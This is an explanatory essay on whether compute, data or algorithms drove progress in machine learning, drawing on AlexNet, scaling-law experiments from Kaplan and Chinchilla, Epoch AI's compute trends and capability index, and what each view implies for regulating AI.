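# What drove the machine-learning boom: computing power, data and algorithms, and what this means for governing AI

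## The three inputs to machine learning: compute, data and algorithms

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn skills from examples, rather than following rules that a programmer wrote, as older programs did. Since about 2012, machine-learning programs have gone from sorting photographs to writing software and solving olympiad mathematics problems. Building one requires compute, data and algorithms. Compute is computing power, meaning either the arithmetic that training requires or the chips that do it. Data is the material the program learns from. Algorithms are the design of the program and the procedure that trains it. All three have improved enormously, and researchers disagree about which contributed most to the progress.

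### AlexNet

Histories of the boom usually start in autumn 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest with a program now known as AlexNet. The contest drew on ImageNet, a collection of over 15 million photographs from the web that paid workers had sorted into roughly 22,000 categories. Entrants received about 1.2 million labelled images in 1,000 categories, and their programs had to name the objects in 150,000 new images. Each program could make five guesses per image, and its error rate was the share of images for which all five were wrong. In the official results, AlexNet's error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, a team from Tokyo.

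The 15.3% error rate makes AlexNet look slightly better than it was, because it came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on the full 15 million images. With only the supplied images, the Toronto team got 16.4%, and a single network got 18.2%, which would still have won easily.

AlexNet is a neural network, made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, adds them up and passes on a result. The adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, and AlexNet had 60 million. Training means showing the network an example, comparing its output with the right answer, and adjusting every parameter slightly to reduce the error. Researchers had worked out this adjustment procedure, backpropagation, by the 1980s, and they were already building convolutional networks, the type AlexNet belongs to, which slide the same small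 filters across every part of an image. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of their paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the Toronto researchers explain that the idea disappointed for so long because deep networks needed far more labelled data and hugely more computation.

The computing power came from graphics chips developed for video games. These chips do huge numbers of simple multiplications at the same time, which is what a neural network needs. Training one network in Krizhevsky's bedroom took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580s, gaming cards that sold for about $500 each. The network was too big for the 3 gigabytes of memory on one card, so the team split it across two.

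The data came from ImageNet. Earlier labelled collections mostly held tens of thousands of images, and a network with 60 million parameters can memorise a set that small. Even ImageNet's 1.2 million images were not quite enough. The slides that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) prepared for the contest include the bullet point "More data = good", and the team cropped and mirrored the images to multiply the training examples 2,048-fold, although the copies were very alike.

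The old network type also needed new techniques. Units in earlier networks passed their output through a curve that levels off. AlexNet's units pass on any positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise, or f(x) = max(0, x). A small test network with this change reached the same training error in a sixth of the steps. This is algorithmic progress as researchers now use the term, a reduction in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Another technique, dropout, switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each step, which keeps the network from relying on a few memorised details. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps, so this algorithm let the team use extra compute to make up for a shortage of data.

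Credit is hard to divide among the three inputs because they partly substitute for one another, yet AlexNet would have failed if any one had been missing. Statements by Krizhevsky and colleagues support crediting each of them. They expected their results to improve "simply" by waiting for faster chips and bigger datasets. They also wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks using older types of artificial neuron, and in their epilogue they called the labelled dataset "the essential missing ingredient".

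The contest's later years serve as a rough experiment because the supplied training images stayed the same. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists winning error rates of 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, when the classification contest ended; a trained person's error rate is about 5%. The winning error rate fell about sevenfold from AlexNet's 16.4% with no growth in the supplied data. Faster chips and better network designs arrived together in those years, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

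### How a language model is made

AlexNet learned from images that people had labeled by hand. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns mostly from text that needs no labels, because the right answer is the next word in the text.

The first stage is pretraining. Software splits a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability was 25%, the loss is 1.39; at 50%, it is 0.69; at 100%, it is 0. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss. Researchers use "pretraining loss" to mean the average loss on text the model has not seen, so lower is better. Some papers report perplexity instead, which is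 e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 1.39 is a perplexity of 4, which is equivalent to choosing among four equally likely tokens. Because real text is partly unpredictable, loss cannot reach its theoretical minimum of 0, and perplexity cannot reach its minimum of 1.

The unit for counting the work is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. For pretraining a language model a simple rule gives a good estimate:

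C = 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter per token. To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter about once per token, in one multiplication and one addition, which takes 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters means running backwards through the network, which takes about twice as many operations, or 4 FLOP. A model with 100 billion parameters (10¹¹) that trains on 10 trillion tokens (10¹³) therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

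The same counting works for AlexNet with one change. A convolutional network reuses each filter all over the image, so the number to count is its 630 million connections, not its 60 million parameters. Six operations per connection, 1.2 million images and about 90 passes through the set come to roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The imaginary language model takes about 15 million times more. (Many recent language models need an adjustment too: they send each token through only some of their parameters, and N should then count only those.)

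The rule also shows why the effects of compute and data are hard to separate. For a model of a given size, doubling the training tokens doubles the compute. A large new model uses more of both than a small old one, so either could explain a better result.

After pretraining, models are trained further, and a growing part of this training is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, often ones with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems or code that must pass tests, and training makes whatever led to success more likely. C = 6ND does not cover this stage, so a model's full training compute is the pretraining figure plus the compute used in later stages. Reinforcement learning also blurs the line between compute and data, because much of what the model learns from is its own attempts, which take compute to produce.

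Running a finished model to get answers, called inference, also takes compute, and the amount is partly a choice. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, developers have sold "reasoning models", which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by over 100 experts, found that gains increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training (pretraining), including this extra computing during inference, and that more compute in pretraining still helps. Pretraining may therefore account for a smaller share of the gains, but two of the other sources, reinforcement learning and long inference, run on the same chips.

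### Scoring capability

To argue about what drove the improvement, we need a way to measure it. Pretraining loss is precise, but it covers only the first stage of training, and a small drop in it may or may not mean that a model can do something new. Most people use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions scored from 0 to 100%.

Benchmarks quickly become too easy to measure progress. In scores collected by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, OpenAI's GPT-4 of March 2023 got 92% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 1% on a mock version of the AIME, a hard American competition for school students. GPT-5, from August 2025, got 87% on the mock AIME and 25% on FrontierMath, which is much harder still. GPT-4's score on GSM8K was already so high that the test can't measure the gap between the two models.

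The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a way round this. It rests on work by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who borrowed a technique from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Every model gets one number, its capability. Every benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that links them:

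expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The expected score rises towards 100% as capability increases and falls towards zero as it decreases, and the slope sets how sharply it changes. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should get 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should get 59% and 72%. ARC-AGI's steeper slope makes it good at separating models of similar ability near its difficulty, but useless for much weaker or stronger ones.

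A fitting program estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by searching for the values that best reproduce all the observed scores. Not every model has to be tested on every benchmark, as long as there is enough overlap to link them. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings. Scores from models tested on both GSM8K and the mock AIME determine the difference in difficulty between those two tests, and scores from models tested on both the mock AIME and FrontierMath do the same for that pair. These links place GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the same scale.

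Epoch AI's index of model capabilities uses an arbitrary scale, fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-4 scores 126, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 162, with a 90% interval of 159 to 166. Since reasoning models appeared, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 a year for models without that ability. According to Epoch AI, when the index launched, a 5-point increase corresponded to about a doubling in the length of task a model could finish, measured by how long a person would need.

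The ECI's fit uses neither release dates nor training compute, so the method does not assume the upward trend, and researchers can plot the ECI against compute without circular reasoning.

Ho and colleagues concede that the index reduces many capabilities to one number. In their data, Claude models scored higher than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and lower on one that involves images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the reverse. Developers can also tune models to do well on popular tests. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do this more aggressively, in which case the index would understate how far those models trail. According to the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic has used the same method on its own models, adding internal benchmarks. Scores on its version, the AECI, need not match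 Epoch's.

### Three views of the boom, and why a government should care

One view credits the boom mainly to compute, because developers used vastly more arithmetic to train their models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, states that "the story is dominated by scale." It reports that training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold every year since 2020, though it also counts electrical power and data as part of scale. A second view emphasizes data, on the grounds that networks are only as good as the examples they learn from and that the decisive advances came when someone assembled a larger or better set, as ImageNet's builders did. A third view attributes most of the progress to better algorithms. Ho and colleagues estimate that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, which would be slightly faster than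 the growth in compute.

Hardly anyone holds only one of these views. People disagree about how much of the progress would have happened if one input had kept growing while the other two stayed fixed. The question is further complicated because better algorithms come partly from experiments, which require compute.

A government that wants to steer or slow AI can act only on inputs that matter and that it can monitor. Compute is the easiest to monitor. Chips are physical goods, and the largest known AI data centre has computing capacity equal to 1.5 million Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, which is difficult to hide. In 2012, however, AlexNet was trained on two gaming cards in a student's bedroom, which no inspector would have noticed. Data is harder to monitor because text is easy to copy, although a large licensed or hand-labelled collection does create contracts and payroll records. Algorithms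 are the hardest. The change that made AlexNet's units train six times faster can be written in one line, and anyone who has read it can use it.

Which policies are worth adopting depends on which input drove most of the progress. If it was compute, controls on chips and limits on the size of training runs target the right input. If it was algorithms, a fixed limit on training runs weakens every year. For example, if the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take under 3 × 10²³ in two years.

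## The view that computing power is the main driver

People who call computing power the main driver of the boom argue that researchers' ingenuity has mattered mostly when it let programs use more computation, and that the big advances came when that computation became affordable.

### The bitter lesson

The best-known version of this view comes from Rich Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Sutton argues that although the price of computing has fallen exponentially for decades, the available compute looks roughly fixed over the few years of a typical research project. The quickest way to improve a program in that time is to build in what people already know about the problem. Once far more compute is available, simpler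 methods overtake these programs, because hand-built knowledge complicates a program and makes extra compute harder to use. Sutton names two kinds of method that can use almost any amount of compute: search, which tries out many possible moves or answers, and learning.

He takes his evidence from four fields. In chess, most researchers had tried to encode human understanding of the game, and they were dismayed when a program relying on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later, though the winning programs also learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, some entrants in a 1970s competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. They lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. In computer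 vision, researchers once wrote programs that looked for edges, simple solid shapes or hand-designed features. Neural networks like AlexNet keep only a few built-in assumptions, such as the sliding filters of convolution, and learn the rest.

Sutton offers these cases as history, without measurements, and he chose them himself. His lesson is that algorithms win in the long run if they can use more compute, which is easy to misread as a claim that algorithms don't matter. Search, self-play and convolution are all algorithms that somebody had to invent, so a reader could accept his lesson and still give the inventors as much credit as the chipmakers.

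A similar idea shaped the companies that build today's largest models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Patel in an early 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he had written a document in 2017 called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In it he argued that "all the cleverness, all the techniques" matter very little, and that only about seven things count. Raw compute comes first, but two of the seven concern data (its quantity, and its quality and breadth). The others are the length of training, a training goal that still works at huge scale, and two technical measures that keep the calculations numerically stable.

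### How fast training compute has grown

Epoch AI has estimated how much compute developers used to train thousands of models, which Sutton's essay doesn't cover. It estimates that training compute for notable models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. (A model counts as notable if, for example, it set a record on a recognised benchmark or gathered over 1,000 citations.) Its estimate for GPT-3, the language model OpenAI published in May 2020, is 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about 660,000 times its estimate for AlexNet, which came out less than eight years earlier. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for Grok 4 from Elon Musk's company xAI, used roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about a billion times as much as AlexNet.

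Developers often publish too little for an exact count, so many of these numbers are estimated from a model's size or from its chips and running time. In Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, a "confident" estimate should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 30. Errors that large matter a lot when judging a single model, but much less for a trend that covers hundreds of models and a billion-fold range.

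Language models were at first trained with far less computing power than the largest systems, but they caught up. A 2024 Epoch AI analysis found that training compute for notable language models had grown 9.5-fold a year since 2017. Among the ten largest, growth slowed to 5-fold a year around mid-2020, about when GPT-3 appeared. More recent data show the same rate, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6, and Epoch AI put the total increase from 2020 to November 2026 at about 10,000-fold.

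Epoch tested whether GPT-4's training compute could have been predicted by extrapolating from GPT-3. Growth of 4 to 5 times a year implies that the largest model would have used 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and Epoch estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵. The figures agree partly because GPT-4 was among the models used to calculate the growth rate. With data only up to June 2020, Epoch's fitted rates run from 3.2 to 6.9 times a year, which would have given a prediction between about 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That range includes the GPT-4 estimate but spans nearly a factor of ten.

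The extra compute had three sources. Epoch AI found that, for the largest models since 2018, developers each year used 1.69 times as many chips as the year before, ran them 1.53 times as long, and had chips that worked 1.41 times as fast. Epoch compares these factors by their logarithms because they multiply. On that basis, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for about a third, and faster chips for about a quarter. (The three multiply to 3.6 a year, a little under the 4.2 that Epoch measures directly, because the records for some models lack one of the figures.) Growth in run length has a limit, since Epoch AI considers runs much longer than a year unlikely in *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*.

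More chips and longer runs both cost money. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that the cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, charging each run for the share of the hardware's working life it used up. Epoch AI's latest figure is higher, at 3.5 times a year. Epoch AI also reports that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 1.49 times as much performance each year since 2023. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, close to the observed fivefold annual growth in compute. On these numbers, bigger budgets accounted for about three-quarters of the recent growth and cheaper computing for about one-quarter.

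This is an awkward fit with Sutton's reasoning, which rests on compute getting cheaper by itself. Cheaper chips alone would have given something like 1.5 times a year. Developers got to 5 by spending more, and they are still doing it: Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million for the whole of 2023. (That covers serving customers as well as training.)

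### The scaling laws of 2020

Compute and ability both went up, but so did many other things, so we can't tell from the historical record alone how much compute contributed. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), a team mostly at OpenAI, ran experiments that changed the scale while keeping the type of network and the source of text the same.

The networks were transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that most large language models now use. The smallest had 768 parameters and the largest 1.5 billion. The text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, limited to links with at least three points, and totaled 20.3 million documents, or about 23 billion tokens. The team held back 660 million tokens for testing and trained some models on as few as 22 million. A standard run adjusted the parameters 250,000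 times, each time on 512 passages of 1,024 tokens. That is about 130 billion tokens, or roughly six passes through the collection.

To isolate the effect of compute, the team recorded each model's loss as training went on and worked out the compute spent so far from the 6ND rule. Small models improve quickly and then flatten out. Large ones are expensive to get going but end up lower. For every amount of compute there is therefore one best size of model, and the team traced the line through these best points. Plotted with both axes logarithmic, the line was nearly straight, and a straight line on such a plot is a power law:

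L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

L is the loss, C is training compute, and C₀ is a constant, about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, whose value depends on how the software splits text into tokens and has no deeper meaning. The exponent is the interesting part. Multiply the compute by ten and the loss is multiplied by 10^−0.05, which is 0.891, a fall of about 11%. It doesn't matter where you start:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Perplexity |
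|---|---|---|
| 7.7 × 10¹⁷ | 3.37 | 29.0 |
| 7.7 × 10¹⁸ | 3.00 | 20.1 |
| 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 2.67 | 14.5 |
| 7.7 × 10²⁰ | 2.38 | 10.8 |

Across the table, increasing compute a thousandfold cuts the perplexity from 29 to 11. Each doubling lowers the loss by only 3.4%, so halving the loss would take about a million (2²⁰) times the compute.

Other choices mattered surprisingly little. A network of 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a network with 48 narrower ones. This result encouraged people who credit compute, because it suggested that adjusting a network's shape made little difference. But the type of network did matter. Kaplan and colleagues also trained LSTMs, an older design, which matched transformers on the first tokens of a passage but fell behind on later ones. So the experiments measure how much compute improves performance once the transformer exists, but they can't show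 how much its invention contributed.

Parts of the paper have not held up. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about five times larger and give it only about twice the data, and they wrote that "Big models may be more important than big data". DeepMind researchers reversed this advice in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla. Kaplan's team also noticed that their formulas contradicted each other at around 9 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and speculated that models might by then have learned nearly all the reliable information in text. Grok 4 used several hundred times that amount (some of it after pretraining), and Amodei said in early 2026 that pretraining was still producing gains.

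The general form of the law has held up better than its numbers. A recent textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), writes it as L = L∞ + A·C^−α, where L∞ is a floor that the loss can't go below, which the 2020 formula left out. It also treats any such law as a local description, because the slope changes from one setting to another. The 0.05 exponent describes particular transformers trained on a particular set of web pages linked from Reddit, so there is no reason to expect it to hold exactly for a model built today.

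### Chess, Go, weather, proteins and oil

Language modelling might be a special case, so evidence from fields where people have bought faster computers for decades is useful. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected records of performance and compute in five such fields. For each field, they fitted a straight line between performance and the logarithm of compute, then calculated how much of the variation in performance the line explained.

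| Field | Gain from ten times the compute | Variation explained | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs, 1957–2019 | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
| Go programs, since 1990 | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
| US temperature forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | Error about ⅓ °F smaller | 73–94% | 18–22 for each forecast length |
| Protein structure prediction | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 5 |
| BP's offshore oil exploration | Success rate 43 percentage points higher | 85%, after removing the time trend | 33 |

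On the Elo scale used to rate chess players, a player with a 242-point advantage over an opponent should score about 80% against them. The engineers who built Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov, planned their hardware using the rule that each tenfold gain in speed would add 200 points.

As with language models, steady gains in performance needed exponential growth in compute, which grew by 38% a year in chess and 145% a year in protein folding. When Thompson and colleagues refitted their data as power laws, the exponents were between 0.02 and 0.11, with 0.05 for both chess and Go. Kaplan's exponent is also 0.05, but this is a coincidence, since Elo points and loss are different things. In all these fields, the returns to compute are low and the growth in compute is huge.

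Two of the five results deserve little weight. For proteins, Thompson and colleagues went through around 200 papers and found usable compute figures for only five models. The oil result depends on separating two large, opposite trends. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020. At 43 points per tenfold increase, that alone would have raised its success rate by well over 200 percentage points, which is impossible. The model cancels this gain with an estimated loss of 14 points a year as the easy oil runs out, and a small error in either trend would change the other a lot. The weather result is much more reliable. Three-day forecasts were off by an average of 5.8 °F in 1972 and 3.0 °F in 2017, and the computing records are good.

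The percentages are the share of variation that goes along with compute. Algorithms also improved year after year, and a calculation with compute as its only input attributes to compute the effects of anything that rose with it. Thompson and colleagues partly concede this, writing that their figure for compute implicitly includes the algorithm changes needed to use it.

In chess, the fitted line leaves 12% of the variation for everything except compute, but better algorithms evidently mattered much more than that suggests. Thompson and colleagues cite a test which found that a modern chess program, running on a single 100 MHz desktop computer from 1994, would have played at Kasparov's level. A few years later, Deep Blue needed 480 special-purpose processors examining 200 million positions a second to do that. Old programs also become much stronger on modern hardware, so compute mattered a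 great deal too, and the two contributions don't add up to 100%.

Progress in Go followed a similar pattern. In 2006 programmers adopted Monte Carlo tree search, a new way of deciding which lines of play to explore, and their programs improved sharply. Two years later the team behind the program MoGo ran the new method on a supercomputer. The extra compute helped, but nobody had much reason to buy so much of it for Go before the algorithm was available.

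### Whether compute causes the gains

One objection is that the company with the most chips usually has the most money, which also buys talented researchers, cleaner data and time to experiment. If so, compute might be more a sign of a laboratory's wealth than the cause of its good models. Epoch's trend lines can't separate the two explanations, because everything in them rises together.

Experiments can separate the effect of computing power from differences in talent or budget between laboratories. In the 2020 scaling work, the same researchers trained small and large models on the same text, and the large ones did better. Thompson and colleagues describe a similar test that NOAA, the US forecasting agency, runs routinely. Before asking for a bigger computer, it takes a calculation that has to finish in one hour, lets it run for two, and checks whether the forecast improves. They also argue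 that organisations would not have paid hundreds of millions of dollars for computers that made no difference. This argument is weaker, because companies can all overspend at once, particularly when each is afraid of falling behind.

The evidence that compute improves performance is about as good as evidence gets in this field. How much of the historical improvement it accounts for is a separate question, and the usual quotations blur the two. In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI called compute "the best predictor of broad AI capabilities we have" and credited about two-thirds of the past decade's gains in language models to increases in scale. But compute could be an excellent predictor because it rises along with the real causes, and "scale" in that estimate means bigger models, which usually also train on more data.

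### Falling returns

An exponent of 0.05 looks like a poor return compared with the 0.25 to 0.4 that Thompson and colleagues cite for ordinary physical capital, such as buildings and machines, in national economies. A 1% increase in capital therefore raises output several times as much as a 1% increase in compute improves a chess program.

Compute can be the main driver despite its weak returns if it grows fast enough, as it did from 2020 to 2026. An input's yearly contribution is roughly its exponent multiplied by its growth rate. If a country's capital grows 3% a year with an exponent of 0.3, it adds about 0.9% a year to output, whereas compute that grows fivefold a year with an exponent of 0.05 lowers the loss by almost 8% a year. This improvement continues only as long as compute keeps multiplying, and three-quarters of its recent growth came from larger budgets.

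A second reply, which Kaplan and colleagues hint at, is that the loss can't fall to zero, so progress should be measured by the distance left to its lowest possible value, or floor. They very roughly guessed the floor at 1.7. With ten times the compute, a model with a loss of 2.38, the last row of the loss table, would reach 2.12. That drop is 11% of the total loss but 38% of the distance to 1.7. If the floor is anywhere near there, the last few percent matter more than they seem to.

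### Lower loss and useful ability

People buy models for the tasks they can do, and loss measures only how well a model predicts text. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that it remained to be seen whether a lower loss would carry over to real language tasks, and that smooth improvement in the loss might hide sudden changes in what a model could do. Their only evidence on the point was that models trained on the Reddit-linked pages also got better at predicting books, Wikipedia and other web text as they grew. This is reassuring about the breadth of the improvement, but it still measures only prediction.

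Six years later Jared Kaplan, who led that research and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures showing that a lower pretraining loss does not always mean a more capable model. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report of December 2026, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the AECI, Anthropic's own capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than the company's o3 model but also a lower capability score. Kaplan attributes this to reinforcement learning, which can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss.

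People who credit compute can answer that reinforcement learning also depends on it. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic sees the same scaling in reinforcement learning as in pretraining, across many kinds of task, and that other companies have published results in which scores on mathematics contests rise in proportion to the logarithm of training time. This may well be true, but the evidence is thinner than for pretraining. Anyone with enough chips could repeat the experiments behind the 2020 laws, but Patel pointed out that no public scaling law exists for reinforcement learning. Amodei also runs a company that has bet billions of dollars on the answer.

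Patel also objected, and thought even Sutton might agree, that a system that really learned as people do wouldn't need billions of dollars' worth of data and compute, or specially built practice environments to teach it Excel. Amodei accepted that there is a puzzle, since models train on trillions of tokens and no human sees trillions of words, but he guessed that it probably doesn't matter. He said that evolution has already built a great deal into the human brain, while a model starts from random numbers.

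Amodei used OpenAI's early language models to explain how models come to handle tasks they were never trained on. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow body of fiction and generalised poorly. GPT-2 was trained on a broad sample of the web and could continue the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices. Amodei attributes the improvement to the breadth of the text. GPT-2 also used about a hundred times as much compute as GPT-1, according to Epoch's records.

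## The view that data is the main driver

People who think data drives progress argue that a network can't learn what its examples don't contain, and that compute helps it learn more from those examples. Amodei's explanation of GPT-2, that broader text made the difference, applies this view to a single model. Its supporters think much of the progress others attribute to bigger computers or cleverer algorithms came from people finding more text and choosing it better.

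### Web text and 300 million photographs

Three years before AlexNet, three Google researchers, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009), urged their colleagues in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* to stop looking for elegant theories of language and collect more data. Language researchers of their generation had learned with the Brown Corpus, a million English words with hand-checked part-of-speech labels. In 2006 Google released counts from a trillion words of web pages, which had no labels and included misspellings and broken sentences. The paper argued that having a million times more words more than made up for these flaws.

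The programs that used such counts were crude. They guessed the next word in a sentence by looking up how often each short run of words had appeared before. Researchers had built far more refined models, but Halevy and colleagues reported that "simple models and a lot of data trump more elaborate models" that had less data to learn from. They also explained why machine translation was doing better than tasks that look easier. People translate documents every day, so examples accumulate without researchers paying for them, whereas nobody diagrams sentences unless a researcher pays for it. They also cited a program by James Hays and Alexei Efros that fills the hole left by cutting a car or a person out of a photo, using parts of other photos. It did badly with thousands of photos to borrow from but well with millions.

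"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" recommended using unlabelled text, and every large language model now begins by training on it. The paper also favoured counting actual words over letting a program learn its own abstract representations, on the grounds that these were hard to learn and hard to check. That advice has not held up, because neural networks learn exactly such representations and have displaced the counts. Getting the full value from a trillion words of text also required a better model.

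In 2017 the standard training set for image recognition was still ImageNet's million or so pictures, although chips had become much more powerful and networks much larger. Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, trained on 300 million pictures from a Google collection related to the data behind its image search. Software had assigned the labels, in 18,291 categories, and about one in five was wrong. For example, it confused tortoises with tortoiseshell glasses. Training took two months on 50 graphics chips and made only four passes through the set.

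A network trained on 250 times as many images as ImageNet contains, and then on ImageNet itself, named the right category on its first guess 79.2% of the time, compared with 77.5% for the same design trained on ImageNet alone. Across several vision tasks, performance rose with the logarithm of the number of images, so each tenfold increase added roughly the same amount, and returns diminished much as they do for compute.

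The run with the extra images also took about eight times as many training steps, so data wasn't the only thing that changed. The benefit depended on the size of the network. On a standard object-detection test, the extra images added about 1.9 points to the score of a 50-layer network and 3 points to that of a 152-layer one. An earlier team had seen gains level off with 100 million Flickr photos, and Sun and colleagues suspected that its networks were too small to benefit.

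### The Chinchilla experiment

After the 2020 scaling laws, developers used their extra compute to train bigger models on almost the same amount of text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and a later model from Microsoft and Nvidia had 530 billion, yet both trained on roughly 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) asked in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* whether this was the best use of a fixed amount of compute.

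The DeepMind team trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In one of its three methods, it trained models of different sizes with the same compute budget. Because C = 6ND, the bigger models were trained on fewer tokens. The plot of loss against size formed a valley, with the best size at the bottom, because smaller models had too little capacity and bigger ones were trained on too little text. The team repeated this at nine budgets and found that the best number of parameters and the best number of tokens grew at nearly the same rate, each roughly as the square root of compute. Kaplan's team had recommended putting most of any extra compute into model size.

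Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the training schedule. During training, developers gradually shrink the size of the adjustments to the parameters. Kaplan's team used one schedule, designed for 130 billion tokens, and took the results of shorter runs from partway through it, while the adjustments were still large and rough. This made short runs look worse than they were. As a result, the team overestimated the best amount of text at small budgets and underestimated how quickly that amount grows with the budget.

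The DeepMind team also fitted a formula to its results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L, N and D are the loss, parameters and tokens, as before, and the other letters are constants fitted to the experiments. E is the loss that no model can get below. A/N^α is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on too little text. In its most exact form, the data argument is that if the text stays fixed, adding parameters can never bring the loss below E + B/D^β. But adding text with the number of parameters fixed has a similar limit, E + A/N^α, so the formula doesn't favour either input.

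The team tested this directly against Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. The experiments implied that the same compute, about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, should be used to train a model a quarter of the size on over four times as much text. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. It also beat Gopher on a test of high-school reading comprehension, by 82.3% to 71.6%, and was much cheaper to run.

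The main finding holds despite two weaknesses in the evidence. Chinchilla and Gopher were the only pair of models the team could compare at that scale, and they differed in small ways besides size and amount of training text, such as the procedure for adjusting parameters. The fitted numbers are also less certain than they looked. The published range for one exponent was 0.454 to 0.455, and a replication attempt, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), partly reconstructed the data and disputed that the ranges could be so narrow.

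People who see data as the main driver often cite Chinchilla, though it is an odd example. DeepMind trained it on more tokens than Gopher, but took them from the same dataset. DeepMind had learned how to divide a computing budget between parameters and training tokens, which counts as algorithmic progress under the usual definition.

### Twenty tokens per parameter

Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and has 70 billion parameters. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, D = 20N, where D is the number of training tokens and N the number of parameters. Substituting this into the formula for training compute, C = 6ND, gives C = 120N², so the best number of parameters is the square root of C/120. For 10²⁵ FLOP, C/120 is 8.3 × 10²², and its square root is about 2.9 × 10¹¹. By this rule, a developer with that much compute should train a model with about 290 billion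 parameters on about 5.8 trillion tokens. With ten times the compute, both figures rise by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, to about 910 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens.

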